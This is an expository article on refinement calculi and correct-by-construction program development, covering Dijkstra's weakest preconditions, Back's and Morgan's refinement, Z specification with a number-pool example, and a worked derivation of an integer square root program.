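# Refinement calculi and correctness-by-construction development methods

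## What it means to develop a program by proved steps

In correctness by construction, a programmer derives a program from a specification and proves each step. The specification states precisely what the program must achieve, but may leave open how. Each step settles something that was still open, such as the choice of an algorithm or the layout of the data, and comes with a proof that the new version can replace the old one. This relation between the two versions is called refinement, and a refinement calculus is a set of rules for taking such steps. Development methods such as B and Event-B add notations, along with software tools that generate the formulas to prove.

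The more familiar way to verify software is to write the program first and prove it correct afterwards. Developing a program by proved steps uses much the same mathematics, which computer scientists worked out between the late 1960s and the late 1980s.

### Programs as changes of state

A state is a list of variables with their values, such as x = 2 and y = 11. Running a program takes the computer from an initial state to a final one. The three-line program below finds the position k of a largest entry in a list f(0), f(1), …, f(n−1). It is slightly rearranged from Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975).

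```
k := 0;  j := 1;
do j ≠ n →  if f(k) ≥ f(j) → skip  []  f(j) ≥ f(k) → k := j  fi;
            j := j + 1  od
```

The sign := gives a variable a new value, and "skip" does nothing. The part between "do" and "od" repeats while j differs from n. The part between "if" and "fi" has two branches, each with a guard, the condition under which that branch may run. The variable j moves along the list while k holds the position of the best entry so far.

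The precondition, which the programmer may assume before the program runs, is n > 0, since an empty list has no largest entry. The postcondition, which must hold when the program ends, is that k lies between 0 and n−1 and that f(k) ≥ f(i) for every position i in the list.

On the list 3, 7, 7, 2 the program may end with k = 1 or k = 2. When j reaches the second 7, both guards are true, and the program text doesn't specify which branch runs. This is nondeterminism, a choice left to a later step, and here either answer meets the postcondition. Dijkstra wrote that he had to overcome "considerable mental resistance" before taking such programs seriously, because irreproducible behaviour usually meant a hardware fault on the unreliable machines he was used to. He added that he could never have found his calculus without overcoming that resistance.

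The loop works because of an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every pass preserves. Here the invariant is that 0 ≤ k < j ≤ n and f(k) ≥ f(i) for every i below j. When the loop stops, j equals n, and the invariant then gives the postcondition. Termination needs a separate argument, which uses n − j as a variant. This quantity drops by one on each pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop must end.

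### The weakest precondition

For a program S and a postcondition R, Dijkstra defined the weakest precondition wp(S, R) as the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to terminate with R true. One computes it by working backwards from R.

For an assignment x := E, the rule is to replace x by E throughout R. If x ≥ 0 must hold after x := x − 1, then x − 1 ≥ 0 must hold before it, which means x ≥ 1.

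For a sequence, the weakest precondition of the second part becomes the postcondition of the first:

wp(S1; S2, R) = wp(S1, wp(S2, R))

The second branch of the list program executes k := j; j := j + 1. It must preserve the main part of the invariant, R, which is "f(k) ≥ f(i) for every i < j". For R to hold after j := j + 1, "f(k) ≥ f(i) for every i < j + 1" must hold before it. For that to hold after k := j, "f(j) ≥ f(i) for every i < j + 1" must hold before it. So the branch preserves R exactly when the entry at j is at least as large as every entry before it. By the invariant, f(k) is already at least as large as all of those entries, so it is enough to test f(j) ≥ f(k), which is the guard in the program.

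For a conditional, at least one guard must be true, and every true guard must imply the weakest precondition of its branch, because any branch with a true guard may run. Dijkstra used this rule to derive a program that sets m to the larger of x and y. The postcondition R is that m equals x or y, and that m ≥ x and m ≥ y. He first tried m := x and used wp(m := x, R), which simplifies to x ≥ y, as its guard. A conditional with only this branch fails when y is larger, so he added m := y, whose guard, by the same calculation, is y ≥ x. At least one of the two guards is always true, so the weakest precondition of the whole conditional is "true" and the program works from every starting state.

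Loops are harder. Their weakest precondition has an exact definition, but in practice programmers rely on an invariant and a variant. The calculus does not supply these, and Dijkstra regarded finding them as invention.

### Refinement

A program Q refines a program P, in symbols P ⊑ Q, when for every postcondition R

wp(P, R) implies wp(Q, R).

If P is certain to achieve a result from some starting state, Q is certain to achieve it from that state too. Back (1980), in *On the notion of correct refinement of programs*, started from a more intuitive requirement, that the new program must satisfy every specification the old one satisfied. He proved that for total correctness, which requires a program to terminate with the right result, this is equivalent to the condition on weakest preconditions. He also pointed out that requiring identical behaviour would be too strict, since it would rule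 out many useful steps.

*On the Refinement Calculus* (Morgan, Robinson and Gardiner, 1988) gives a small example. Program P may halve x if x is even, and may divide x by 3 if x is a multiple of 3. Program Q halves x if x is even and otherwise divides it by 3, dropping any remainder.

| Starting value of x | Result of P | Result of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 or 2 | 3 |
| 7 | no guarantee, not even of ending | 2 |
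| 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 3 | 3 |
| 11 | no guarantee, not even of ending | 3 |

Q removes a choice that P allows at 6, and it works at 7 and 11, where P might fail. Both changes affect the weakest preconditions. For the postcondition x = 3, P is certain to succeed only from 9, because from 6 it might end with 2. Q is certain to succeed from 6, 9 and 11. P's set is contained in Q's, as the definition requires, and the same is true for every other postcondition. P does not refine Q, because only Q is certain to reach x = 3 from 11.

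Refinement does not require 2 to be a sensible result for 7. P guarantees nothing for odd inputs, so any behaviour on them is acceptable, and a client who cares about odd inputs has to include them in the specification.

Refinement has equivalent definitions. In *Refinement*, Cavalcanti, Sampaio and Woodcock say that Q refines P when a free choice between P and Q is the same program as P, which means that Q adds no behaviour that P did not allow. Meyer and Weber (2025), in *Meanings as programs*, rebuild the theory from elementary set theory. They use one concept for both specifications and programs and base refinement on the subset relation. All their theorems have been checked by machine.

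The definition of refinement must include termination. If it required only partial correctness, meaning that the result is right if the program ends, an endless loop would refine every program. Back showed that for deterministic programs, using partial correctness reverses the relation, so that a step may shrink the set of states from which the program ends but may never enlarge it.

### Chaining steps and refining parts in place

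Refinement is transitive. If P ⊑ Q and Q ⊑ S, then P ⊑ S, because implication between weakest preconditions is transitive. A developer can therefore start with a specification S0, write versions S1, S2 and so on up to a final program Sn, prove that each version refines the one before, and conclude that Sn refines S0 without comparing the two directly.

The other property is monotonicity: if Q refines P, then putting Q in the place of P inside a larger program refines the larger program. For a program in which some command C follows P, the proof takes one line:

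wp(P; C, R) = wp(P, wp(C, R)), which implies wp(Q, wp(C, R)) = wp(Q; C, R).

The middle step is legitimate because the definition of refinement covers every postcondition, including wp(C, R). If C comes first, the argument also depends on the fact that strengthening a postcondition never weakens its weakest precondition. Morgan and colleagues state the general result for sequences, conditionals and loops, but it can fail in richer languages. Cavalcanti and colleagues give an example from object-oriented programs, where an improved class need not have the same private attributes as the original, so code that refers to them may no longer work after the replacement.

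Back's own example has both properties. The task is to compute X^Y for positive whole numbers X and Y, using only simple arithmetic. His first version sets u := X, v := Y and z := 1, then, while v ≠ 0, repeats the instruction "decrease v so that R is preserved", which no computer can run. R is the invariant z · u^v = X^Y, together with bounds on u and v, so when v reaches 0, z must equal X^Y. This argument is complete before Back decides how to decrease v.

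One way to carry out the instruction is to subtract 1 from v and multiply z by u. Another is to square u and halve v while v is even, and only then subtract and multiply. Both preserve R, so by monotonicity either can go into the loop, and the proof of the surrounding program remains valid. The second way is faster, computing 3^10 with five multiplications instead of ten. In a further step, added to the chain by transitivity, Back merged the faster version's two nested loops into one.

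### Construction compared with proving finished code

Weakest preconditions work equally well for proving finished code correct. One computes the program's weakest precondition for the intended postcondition and proves that the stated precondition implies it. The case for working in the other direction goes back to Dijkstra's *A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968), where he argued that programmers have to construct the algorithm anyway, so it is more useful to ask how to derive it from the specification.

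In Dijkstra's example, a producer and a consumer run side by side. The producer puts portions of data into a buffer, and the consumer takes them out but must never try to take one from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduced a variable n for the number of portions in the buffer and expressed this requirement as the invariant n ≥ 0. Adding a portion cannot break the invariant, but removing one preserves it only if n ≥ 1. So before he had written any code for waiting, he knew that removal was the only action that might have to wait. He remarked that someone verifying a finished program would also have to read the whole text to make sure that nothing else changed n, whereas the person constructing it already knows this.

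Correll (1978), in *Proving programs correct through refinement*, similarly argued that proving a design can stop a development that rests on a wrong decision, and that the design seems simpler to prove than the final, perhaps optimised, program. Back's exponentiation program is a small example of this simplicity, since the main argument does not involve squaring or halving.

The approach offers little for code that already exists, short of deriving it again. It also leaves the hard thinking to the programmer. Dijkstra conceded that the last step of his buffer derivation was large, and that to several early readers it still came out of "The Magician's Box". In 1975 he warned against concluding that all programs should be developed with his calculus. He reported building a whole multiprogramming system by the constructive approach, but neither that report nor a worked example shows whether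 the method is worth the effort, which depends on project costs.

### Where the method came from

Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) gave a notation linking a precondition, a program and its result, with a proof rule for each programming construct. The rules did not cover termination. Hoare also noted that a programmer may always replace a subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness, which is close to the later idea of refinement. According to *Correct by construction* (2018), Hoare's method proved difficult to use in practice. In 1971 Niklaus Wirth presented programming as a series of design decisions that break tasks into subtasks and data into data structures. Dijkstra's weakest preconditions followed in 1975 and covered termination.

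Until then, programmers mostly relied on intuition to judge whether a step was correct. Back (1978), in the thesis *On the correctness of refinement steps in program development*, required a proof of each step. In the revised version, *Correctness preserving program refinements*, Back (1980) explains that intuition is unreliable here because real steps, such as a change of data structure, are "often far from trivial". Back also put specifications and programs into one language, so that a partly developed program has an exact meaning.

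His specifications consisted of a single condition. Morris (1987), in *A theoretical basis for stepwise refinement and the programming calculus*, and, independently, Morgan extended them to a precondition and a postcondition. Morgan and colleagues at Oxford wanted a way to get from specifications in the Z notation to code. They wrote the two conditions as a command, the specification statement, and collected laws that a programmer can apply without going back to weakest preconditions each time.

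### The order of work

In *Programming from Specifications*, Morgan describes a program as a contract between a client and a programmer. He counts specifications as programs, and says that some programs are too abstract for a computer to run. Development starts with only a specification. The programmer picks a part of it and proposes a replacement, which may be code, a smaller specification or a mixture. The rule for that step yields proof obligations, the formulas that must hold for the step to be correct. Once the programmer has proved, or "discharged", these obligations, they make the replacement and move on to the next part. If the step also changes the data, say from a set to an array, a gluing invariant must link the old variables to the new ones.

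For most of the development, the text has finished loops and assignments around fragments that still only state what must be true. A poor decision can leave a fragment that no code can satisfy, and then the programmer has to go back and choose differently. The work is done when the programmer has replaced every fragment with code and a computer can run the whole text.

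## Writing the specification, with Z as the example

Z is a specification notation based on set theory and logic. Bowen's *The Z Notation* traces it to a 1974 paper on data by Jean-Raymond Abrial, who brought his ideas to Hoare's research group at Oxford in the early 1980s. An international standard followed in 2002.

IBM was an early industrial user of Z. By the early 1980s its transaction-processing system CICS, which banks and other large companies run, had become so complex that extending it was a serious problem. IBM's programmers specified new modules in Z. Woodcock and Davies, in *Using Z*, report that even programmers with no mathematical experience found the notation easy to learn. They also report a "perceived improvement" in quality and reliability, which is weaker evidence than a measured one.

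### Sets, relations and schemas

A Z specification describes what a system stores and how each operation changes it. The writer models the data with mathematical objects chosen for clarity, even if a computer could not store them directly. The simplest is a set. A relation is a set of pairs. In a teaching exercise about air traffic control, Bowen uses a relation to record which sectors of airspace are adjacent, and requires that adjacency be symmetric and that no sector be adjacent to itself. A function is a relation that pairs each first element with at most one second element. Woodcock and Davies model a theatre's ticket sales as a function from seats to customers, so the same seat cannot be sold to two people.

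Z specifications are built from schemas, which are named boxes that declare variables above a line and give conditions on them below it. One schema describes the state, and its conditions are the invariant.

An operation relates the state before to the state after, so its schema contains two copies of every state variable. A prime marks the later copy, so x is the value before and x′ is the value after. Input names end in a question mark and output names end in an exclamation mark. For a state schema S, ΔS includes both copies of the variables, and ΞS also requires that the state does not change.

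Schemas can be combined with logical operators. S ∧ T has the variables and conditions of both schemas. S ∨ T also has the variables of both, but only one schema's conditions need to hold, which suits an operation that may succeed or fail.

### A pool of four numbers

Suppose a system hands out the numbers 1 to 4, perhaps as the names of four communication channels. A user may ask for a number, receives any number that is free, and returns it later. The state is the set of free numbers:

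```
NumberPool
    free : ℙ ℕ              (a set of natural numbers)
    ----------------------
    free ⊆ 1..4
```

The invariant is that every free number lies between 1 and 4. At the start all four are free, so the initial condition is free′ = 1..4. The two operations are:

```
Allocate0
    ΔNumberPool
    n! : ℕ
    ----------------------
    n! ∈ free
    free′ = free \ {n!}     (free without n!)

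Return
    ΔNumberPool
    n? : ℕ
    ----------------------
    n? ∈ 1..4
    n? ∉ free
    free′ = free ∪ {n?}     (free with n? added)
```

The lines below the rule are conditions, and their order does not matter. The equation for free′ describes the set after the operation without giving instructions for computing it.

### Calculating the precondition of allocation

In Z, the precondition of an operation covers exactly those starting states and inputs for which a permitted result exists. Outside it the specification guarantees nothing. The writer need not state the precondition, because it follows from the schema. For Allocate0 the calculation begins with the definition:

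there are values free′ and n! such that free′ ⊆ 1..4, n! ∈ free and free′ = free \ {n!}.

The last condition fixes free′ exactly, so one can substitute its value and drop free′ from the formula. Logicians call this the one-point rule. It leaves

there is a value n! such that free \ {n!} ⊆ 1..4 and n! ∈ free.

By the invariant, free contains only numbers from 1 to 4, and removing one cannot change that. So the first condition is always true, and what remains is "there is a value n! in free", or

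free ≠ ∅.

The calculation exposes a case that Allocate0 does not cover. A quick reader might miss it because Allocate0 contains no explicit condition on the size of the pool. Woodcock and Davies find a similar gap in a car park counter. Its exit operation subtracts one from a count that can never be negative, so the precondition is that the count is above zero. If a car has entered unobserved, the software may have to record an exit when the count is zero. Woodcock and Davies add a case that reports an extra car and leaves the count unchanged.

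The number pool needs a case for an empty pool, along with a report so that the user can distinguish the outcomes:

```
Success
    r! : Report
    ----------------------
    r! = ok

NoneFree
    ΞNumberPool
    r! : Report
    ----------------------
    free = ∅
    r! = none_free

Allocate  =  (Allocate0 ∧ Success) ∨ NoneFree
```

The precondition of a disjunction is the disjunction of the preconditions. For Allocate, this is "free ≠ ∅ or free = ∅", so the operation works in every state. NoneFree does not constrain n!, so n! may be any number after a refusal, and a user has to read the report before using n!.

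This shortcut can fail for conjunctions. Woodcock and Davies describe a stack whose items must stay in order of priority, and an operation that sets the top item's priority to 100. An item on its own can always take priority 100, and the top item of a non-empty stack can change. But the combined operation also requires every other item to have a priority of at most 100, and a writer who calculates the two preconditions separately will miss this requirement.

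### What to include and what to leave open

How much detail a specification needs depends on its use. Woodcock and Davies compare two maps of the London Underground. The 1908 map followed the twists of the tracks, which made it hard to see the order of the stations and where to change trains. The 1933 diagram dropped the geography and kept the connections, so passengers can plan a route with it but cannot tell how far apart two stations are.

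The number pool specification leaves out who holds each number. Including this would require a function from numbers to users, and both operations would need the user's identity as an input. The specification also leaves out how a computer stores the free numbers. An array of four true-or-false values would work, but mentioning it would make the specification longer and rule out other designs.

The condition n! ∈ free is deliberately nondeterministic, so a programmer may hand out the lowest free number or the most recently returned one, whichever is easier. Users cannot rely on any particular order, or on a random choice, since a program that always picks the lowest number is a correct refinement. If a channel must stay idle for a while after use because late messages may still arrive on it, the specification has to include that requirement.

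The writer also decides what to assume about the environment. Other people use the pool too, so a user cannot know whether it is empty, and Allocate covers that case. A user should know which number they hold, so Return assumes that the number is on loan and guarantees nothing otherwise. If the writer cannot rely on users to return only numbers that are on loan, Return needs an error case as well.

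Woodcock and Davies say that Z is not meant for describing timing or concurrency, or qualities such as performance and usability. A specifier needs another notation to describe what happens when two users ask for a number at the same moment, and how long either may have to wait.

### Checking the specification before refining it

Woodcock and Davies write, "A specification without proofs is untested". The easiest check, though, is type checking, which needs no proof. It finds errors such as comparing a number with a set, and Z has had good type checkers for decades.

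The writer next checks that the specification is consistent by proving that an initial state exists, which Woodcock and Davies call the initialisation theorem. For the number pool, the theorem holds because the initial set, 1..4, satisfies the invariant free ⊆ 1..4. If the invariant also required 5 ∈ free, no state could satisfy it. Every operation would then have the precondition "false", so any code would count as a refinement of any operation.

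One can also prove properties that users would expect. For example, allocating a number n and returning it at once should leave the pool unchanged. After the allocation the free set is free \ {n}, so n is not in it and the precondition of Return holds. Returning n gives (free \ {n}) ∪ {n}, which equals free because n was in free before the allocation. Two successful allocations with no return between them also give different numbers, since the second number comes from a set that no longer contains the first. When a proof of this kind fails, the specification is often missing a condition.

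Animation means running a specification on sample values. Z is not executable in general, because a schema may describe a result without giving a way to compute it, but tools can animate parts of the language. The number pool has only 16 possible states, so a tool could try every operation in each one. Starting from the free set {2, 3}, it would show that allocation can return 2 and leave {3}, or return 3 and leave {2}.

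Examples are especially useful for finding conditions that are too weak. If the writer forgets the line free = ∅ in NoneFree, the specification still passes the type checker, an initial state still exists, and both consequences above are still provable. But a program that refuses every request now satisfies the specification.

In *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) use three kinds of test to look for such mistakes in specifications written by language models. A positive test is a correct result that the specification must allow, such as allocating 3 from {2, 3}. A negative-output test is a wrong result that it must exclude, such as a refusal when the free set is {2, 3}, which would expose the forgotten line. A negative-input test is an input that the precondition must exclude, such as returning 5. The researchers turn each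 test into a formula for Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs, and link it to the requirement it came from, so that a failed test points to the clause that needs repair. The expected results come from running a reference program, so an error in that program can make the check wrong.

People who know the application also have to compare the specification with the requirements. Bowen estimates that a good software engineer can read Z effectively after a course of a few days and a week or two of practice. Learning to write it well takes months or even years, but a project needs far fewer writers than readers. The readers include testers, who use the specification to choose their tests. Woodcock and Davies consider a commentary in ordinary language vital because it relates the mathematics to objects in the real world.

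### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to the approach is that every later proof is relative to the specification. No proof can show that the specification captures what people wanted, because their intentions are informal. Ye and colleagues note that faulty programs can pass verification if the specification is too weak, and that an incorrect specification rejects correct programs.

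The number pool specification passes the checks above but still has a serious gap. Suppose Ann allocates 2, and Bob, who has never held it, returns it by mistake. Because 2 is on loan, the precondition of Return is true, and 2 becomes free again. Carol may then receive 2 while Ann is still using it. Code that refines the specification will allow this. The proof about successive allocations does not rule it out, because a return came between the two allocations. The remedy is to record who holds each number, or to establish by other means that users return only their own, but someone has to think of this case first.

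This limits what "proved correct" can mean. The proofs are still useful because they exclude mistakes a programmer could make while implementing a good specification. Testing finished code has a similar weakness, because the tester also needs to know the right answers. Woodcock and Davies argue that trying to prove things about a specification reveals hidden assumptions early. The pool example partly supports this. The calculation revealed the problem with the empty pool, but it took a story about three users to reveal the missing holder.

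Swartout and Balzer (1982), in *On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation*, argued against completing the specification before implementation begins. They gave two reasons. Limits of the available technology may force a change to the specification, as when a programmer stores a stack in an array and so has to limit its depth. An implementation may also suggest features that nobody had thought to ask for. In the number pool, a programmer might keep the free numbers in a queue and notice that this delays the reuse of each number for as long as possible. If users wanted this guaranteed, the specification would have to change, since a set does not record the order in which numbers came back.

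Nondeterminism partly answers Swartout and Balzer's argument. If the original specification permits a refusal when storage runs out, the array can implement it without any change to the specification. This works only for limits that the writer foresaw. More generally, proved development does not require the specification and the program to be written in a fixed order. A team may learn from an implementation, revise the specification and prove the steps again, as long as the final program refines the final specification. The argument is therefore a reason to avoid freezing the specification early, but having one is still valuable. Revising it does add work, because the changes can invalidate finished proofs.

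Berry and Wing (1984) observed that teams had produced good software both by specifying first and by building a prototype first. In both cases, the implementation was the second time that someone had thought carefully about the problem. Berry and Wing suggested that this second round of thinking might matter more than anything else in either method. If they are right, the success of a project that used Z is weak evidence for the notation itself.

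### Why Z needs a separate route to code

A Z schema describes a relation between states, but Z has no loops or assignments to implement it. Cavalcanti and Woodcock, in *ZRC*, call Z's lack of a program development method "a widely recognised problem". Morgan's refinement calculus has such a method but, according to *A logic for schema-based program development*, lacks an expressive specification language. Several researchers have therefore tried to combine Z with the calculus. King (1990), in *Z and the Refinement Calculus*, gave rules for switching between the two notations partway through a development. Cavalcanti and Woodcock later built a fully formalised calculus that keeps Z's notation and style.

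Few projects develop a whole system this way. In *The Way of Z*, Jacky expects that only part of a typical system needs a Z specification, and that programmers might formally derive only a page or two of code.

For the number pool, the switch turns Allocate0 into one of Morgan's specification statements:

free, n : [ free ≠ ∅ , n ∈ free₀ ∧ free = free₀ \ {n} ]

Only the variables before the colon may change. The brackets hold the precondition and then the postcondition, in which free₀ is the initial value of free. The precondition was only implicit in the schema, so the developer has to calculate it before translating the schema into this form.

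## Deriving code from a specification with the refinement calculus

Morgan's specification statement has the general form

w : [pre, post]

and stands for a piece of program that nobody has written yet. If pre is true at the start, the statement must end with post true. It may change only the variables in the list w, known as the frame. A computer cannot run a specification statement, but the statement has a weakest precondition like any other command, so a developer can mix it with code and calculate with the mixture:

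wp(w : [pre, post], R) = pre ∧ (for all values of w, post ⇒ R), with x₀ then replaced by x

The condition pre must hold because the statement guarantees nothing without it. The other part requires every result that post allows to satisfy R. For example, if the statement allocates a number from the pool and R is n ≠ 3, the weakest precondition is that the set of free numbers is not empty and does not contain 3, because allocation may return any free number. The formula replaces x₀ with x because, before the statement runs, a variable's initial value is its current value.

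A specification's frame affects its meaning. The statement x : [true, x = y] is equivalent to x := y, but Morgan and colleagues point out that x, y : [true, x = y] may copy y to x, copy x to y, or set both to some third value.

A program refines the specification w : [pre, post] exactly when starting it with pre true guarantees that it ends with post true and every variable outside w unchanged.

### The working laws

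Each law is a theorem about weakest preconditions. Once someone has proved it, a developer can apply it by checking only its side condition. The versions below are for conditions that do not mention initial values such as x₀.

| Law | Replace | With | Side condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken the precondition | w : [pre, post] | w : [pre′, post] | pre ⇒ pre′ |
| Strengthen the postcondition | w : [pre, post] | w : [pre, post′] | post′ ⇒ post |
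| Contract the frame | w, x : [pre, post] | w : [pre, post] | none |
| Local variable | w : [pre, post] | w, x : [pre, post], with x declared as local | x is a new name |
| Assignment | w : [pre, post] | w := E | pre ⇒ (post with E in place of w) |
| Sequence | w : [pre, post] | w : [pre, mid]; w : [mid, post] | none |
| Conditional | w : [pre, post] | if G → w : [pre ∧ G, post] [] H → w : [pre ∧ H, post] fi | pre ⇒ G ∨ H |
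| Loop | w : [inv, inv ∧ ¬G] | do G → w : [inv ∧ G ∧ V = k, inv ∧ 0 ≤ V < k] od | k is a new name |

In the loop law, inv is the invariant and V is the variant, an expression whose value is a whole number. The name k stands for the value of V at the start of a pass, and it appears in the proofs but not in the finished code. The loop body must preserve the invariant and decrease V without taking it below zero.

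The restriction on initial values matters most for sequences. If post contained x₀, then x₀ in the second half would mean the value of x after the first half ran, which might differ from its original value.

The developer still has to choose the intermediate condition mid, the guards, the invariant, the variant and the expression E. The laws only determine what to prove about each choice.

### Deriving an integer square root

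Given a natural number s, the task is to find its square root, rounded down. All variables are natural numbers, and the specification is

r : [true, r² ≤ s < (r + 1)²]

The program is not allowed to change s, because s is not in the frame. If the program could change s, it could satisfy the postcondition by setting both r and s to 0.

The derivation follows one by Morgan and Ken Robinson, who took the algorithm from Dijkstra's *A Discipline of Programming* (1976). The idea is to trap the root between two numbers, r and q, and to bring them together until they are neighbours. The local variable law adds q to the frame, and the developer then strengthens the postcondition:

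r, q : [true, r² ≤ s < q² ∧ r + 1 = q]

The side condition requires the new postcondition to imply the old one. It does, because r + 1 = q lets us replace q² with (r + 1)².

Let I stand for r² ≤ s < q². For natural numbers, I implies r < q. The sequence law, with I as the intermediate condition, splits the task in two:

r, q : [true, I];  r, q : [I, I ∧ r + 1 = q]

The assignment r, q := 0, s + 1 implements the statement before the semicolon. Its side condition is 0² ≤ s < (s + 1)², which is true for every natural number s.

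The statement after the semicolon already has the form that the loop law needs. The invariant is I, the guard is r + 1 ≠ q, and the developer chooses the width of the interval, q − r, as the variant. The result is

```
do r + 1 ≠ q →
     r, q : [I ∧ r + 1 ≠ q ∧ q − r = k,  I ∧ 0 ≤ q − r < k]
od
```

To narrow the interval, the developer introduces a local variable m and uses the sequence law again, with I ∧ r < m < q ∧ q − r = k as the intermediate condition. The body becomes

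```
r, q, m : [I ∧ r + 1 ≠ q ∧ q − r = k,  I ∧ r < m < q ∧ q − r = k];
r, q, m : [I ∧ r < m < q ∧ q − r = k,  I ∧ 0 ≤ q − r < k]
```

For the upper line, the developer picks m := (r + q) div 2, where div drops any remainder. The assignment law requires this value to lie strictly between r and q. Since r < q and r + 1 ≠ q, q is at least r + 2. So r + q is at least 2r + 2 and at most 2q − 2, which means m is at least r + 1 and at most q − 1. The other parts of the condition do not contain m, so they remain true.

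For the lower line, the developer compares m² with s. The conditional law, with the guards m² ≤ s and m² > s, requires that at least one guard be true, and one of them always is. Two applications of the assignment law finish the work:

- If m² ≤ s, the assignment is r := m. The invariant becomes m² ≤ s < q², which follows from the guard and the old invariant. The new width, q − m, is positive and smaller than k because r < m < q.
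- If m² > s, the assignment is q := m. The invariant becomes r² ≤ s < m², which again follows from the guard and the old invariant. The new width, m − r, is positive and smaller than k for the same reason.

No specification statements remain, and the program, with q and m as local variables, is

```
r, q := 0, s + 1;
do r + 1 ≠ q →
     m := (r + q) div 2;
     if m² ≤ s → r := m  []  m² > s → q := m  fi
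od
```

For s = 40 it runs as follows.

| r | q | m | m² | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 20 | 400 | q := 20 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 100 | q := 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 25 | r := 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 49 | q := 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 36 | r := 6 |
| 6 | 7 | | | stop, with the result 6 |

The derivation also shows which decisions the developer could change. Any m strictly between r and q works, so m := r + 1 gives another correct program, and only the proof for that assignment changes. This program is much slower for large numbers, needing 1,001 passes for s = 1,000,000, while bisection needs about 20. The proof assumes that integers can be arbitrarily large. On a machine with 32-bit integers, m² may overflow, and a developer who cares about this has to include the limits in the specification.

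Morgan and Robinson insist on keeping the whole derivation, because people will still make mistakes and will need the record to correct them safely. They hope the calculus makes algorithms easier to discover, but claim only that it helps people avoid trivial mistakes and record the steps.

### How a derivation goes wrong

Suppose the developer forgets the upper bound and takes r² ≤ s ∧ r < q as the invariant. This invariant is too weak, because s < (r + 1)² no longer follows when the loop stops with r + 1 = q. For s = 40, the values r = 0 and q = 1 satisfy both the invariant and the exit condition, but 0 is not the integer square root of 40. The developer finds the error when strengthening the postcondition, because the implication in the side condition is false.

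Leaving out the variant is more dangerous, because the developer can still prove everything else. The loop body would only have to meet r, q : [I ∧ r + 1 ≠ q, I]. The command skip meets this specification, since it changes nothing and so preserves I, but the loop would then run forever. With the variant, skip fails because it cannot turn q − r = k into q − r < k. The variant also exposes less obvious errors. If the developer asked for r ≤ m < q instead of r < m < q, then m could equal r, in which case r := m would change nothing, so the proof that q − m < k would fail.

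A derivation can also go wrong even though the developer has proved every side condition. Suppose the developer decides that the loop should move only r and contracts the frame of its body:

r : [I ∧ r + 1 ≠ q ∧ q − r = k,  I ∧ 0 ≤ q − r < k]

The law for contracting the frame has no side condition, so this is a valid refinement. But when s = 40, r = 6 and q = 10, no value of r lets the body both narrow the interval and preserve the invariant. Without changing q, the body can narrow the interval only by increasing r to at least 7, but the invariant requires r² to be at most 40.

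A specification statement is feasible if, for every state that satisfies pre, some values of the frame variables satisfy post. Morgan calls an infeasible statement a miracle. The extreme case is w : [true, false], which always terminates and establishes the postcondition false. Dijkstra had ruled out such programs with his "law of the excluded miracle", which requires wp(P, false) to be false for any program P that a computer can run.

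This law is also why a miracle can never lead to incorrect code. By the formula for its weakest precondition, an infeasible specification is certain to establish "false" from some starting state. Anything that refines it must also be certain to do so from that state, and by Dijkstra's law no executable program can. The developer therefore cannot refine the specification to code, and Cavalcanti and colleagues advise returning to an earlier step and making a different choice.

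### Why miracles are useful in calculation

Morgan could have added a feasibility check to every law, but he left the checks out because the laws are simpler without them. The loop law, for example, has no side condition on the invariant, the guard or the variant. If a developer chose r − q as the variant for the square root, the body would have to make r − q at least zero while keeping r below q, as the invariant requires. That body is infeasible, so the choice cannot produce a program.

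The disadvantage is that a developer may continue for several steps before noticing a mistake. Morgan and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend applying the feasibility test to the original specification, since nobody can implement one that is miraculous from the start. A specification whose precondition is calculated from a Z schema passes automatically, because the precondition covers only states in which a permitted result exists.

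Morgan compares miracles to negative numbers, which simplify arithmetic even though nobody can take three apples from two. Miracles can likewise appear in the middle of a calculation and be gone by the end. Suppose a variable y may already hold the square root of s from an earlier run. Checking this is much cheaper than computing the root, so the developer writes two commands:

```
y² ≤ s < (y + 1)²  →  r := y
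not (y² ≤ s < (y + 1)²)  →  the bisection program
```

Each is a guarded command outside any conditional. Its weakest precondition for R is "if the guard is true, then the command after the arrow establishes R". When the guard is false, this holds for every R, including "false", so each command on its own is a miracle. The developer can prove separately that each one refines the square-root specification. A free choice between them also refines the specification, and a computer can run it because exactly one guard is true in every state. Morgan gives the general pattern for any function that is hard to compute but easy to invert.

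### How Back, Morris and Morgan differ

Back, Morris and Morgan all based their work on weakest preconditions and used the same definition of refinement. Back's early specifications, with their single condition, could not express miracles, whereas Morris and Morgan both allowed infeasible pairs of conditions. Morris's presentation is more abstract, while Morgan's group concentrated on practical laws and did not try to make their collection complete.

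Back later worked with Joakim von Wright on an account based on lattice theory, the study of ordered sets in which any two elements have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. The elements are programs, and the order is refinement. The bottom element is "abort", which guarantees nothing, so every program refines it. The top element is the miracle, which refines every program. The greatest lower bound of r := 1 and r := 2 is the program that may do either, because it is the most refined program that both refine.

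The main benefit of ordering programs by refinement is that it gives recursion a meaning. A recursive procedure must satisfy an equation X = F(X), where F is its body, which may have many solutions. A theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees a least solution when the set of programs is a complete lattice and F preserves refinement. Cavalcanti and colleagues illustrate this with a procedure that only calls itself. Every program satisfies its equation, and the least one is "abort", which is the right meaning for a procedure that never returns.

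Back and von Wright also showed that a very small set of primitive commands can define the others. Marsh (1999), in *Program Refinement using a Universal Law*, considered building a practical language this way but decided against it. Even an ordinary assignment is complicated when written in terms of the primitives, and he expected the proof obligations to become complicated too.

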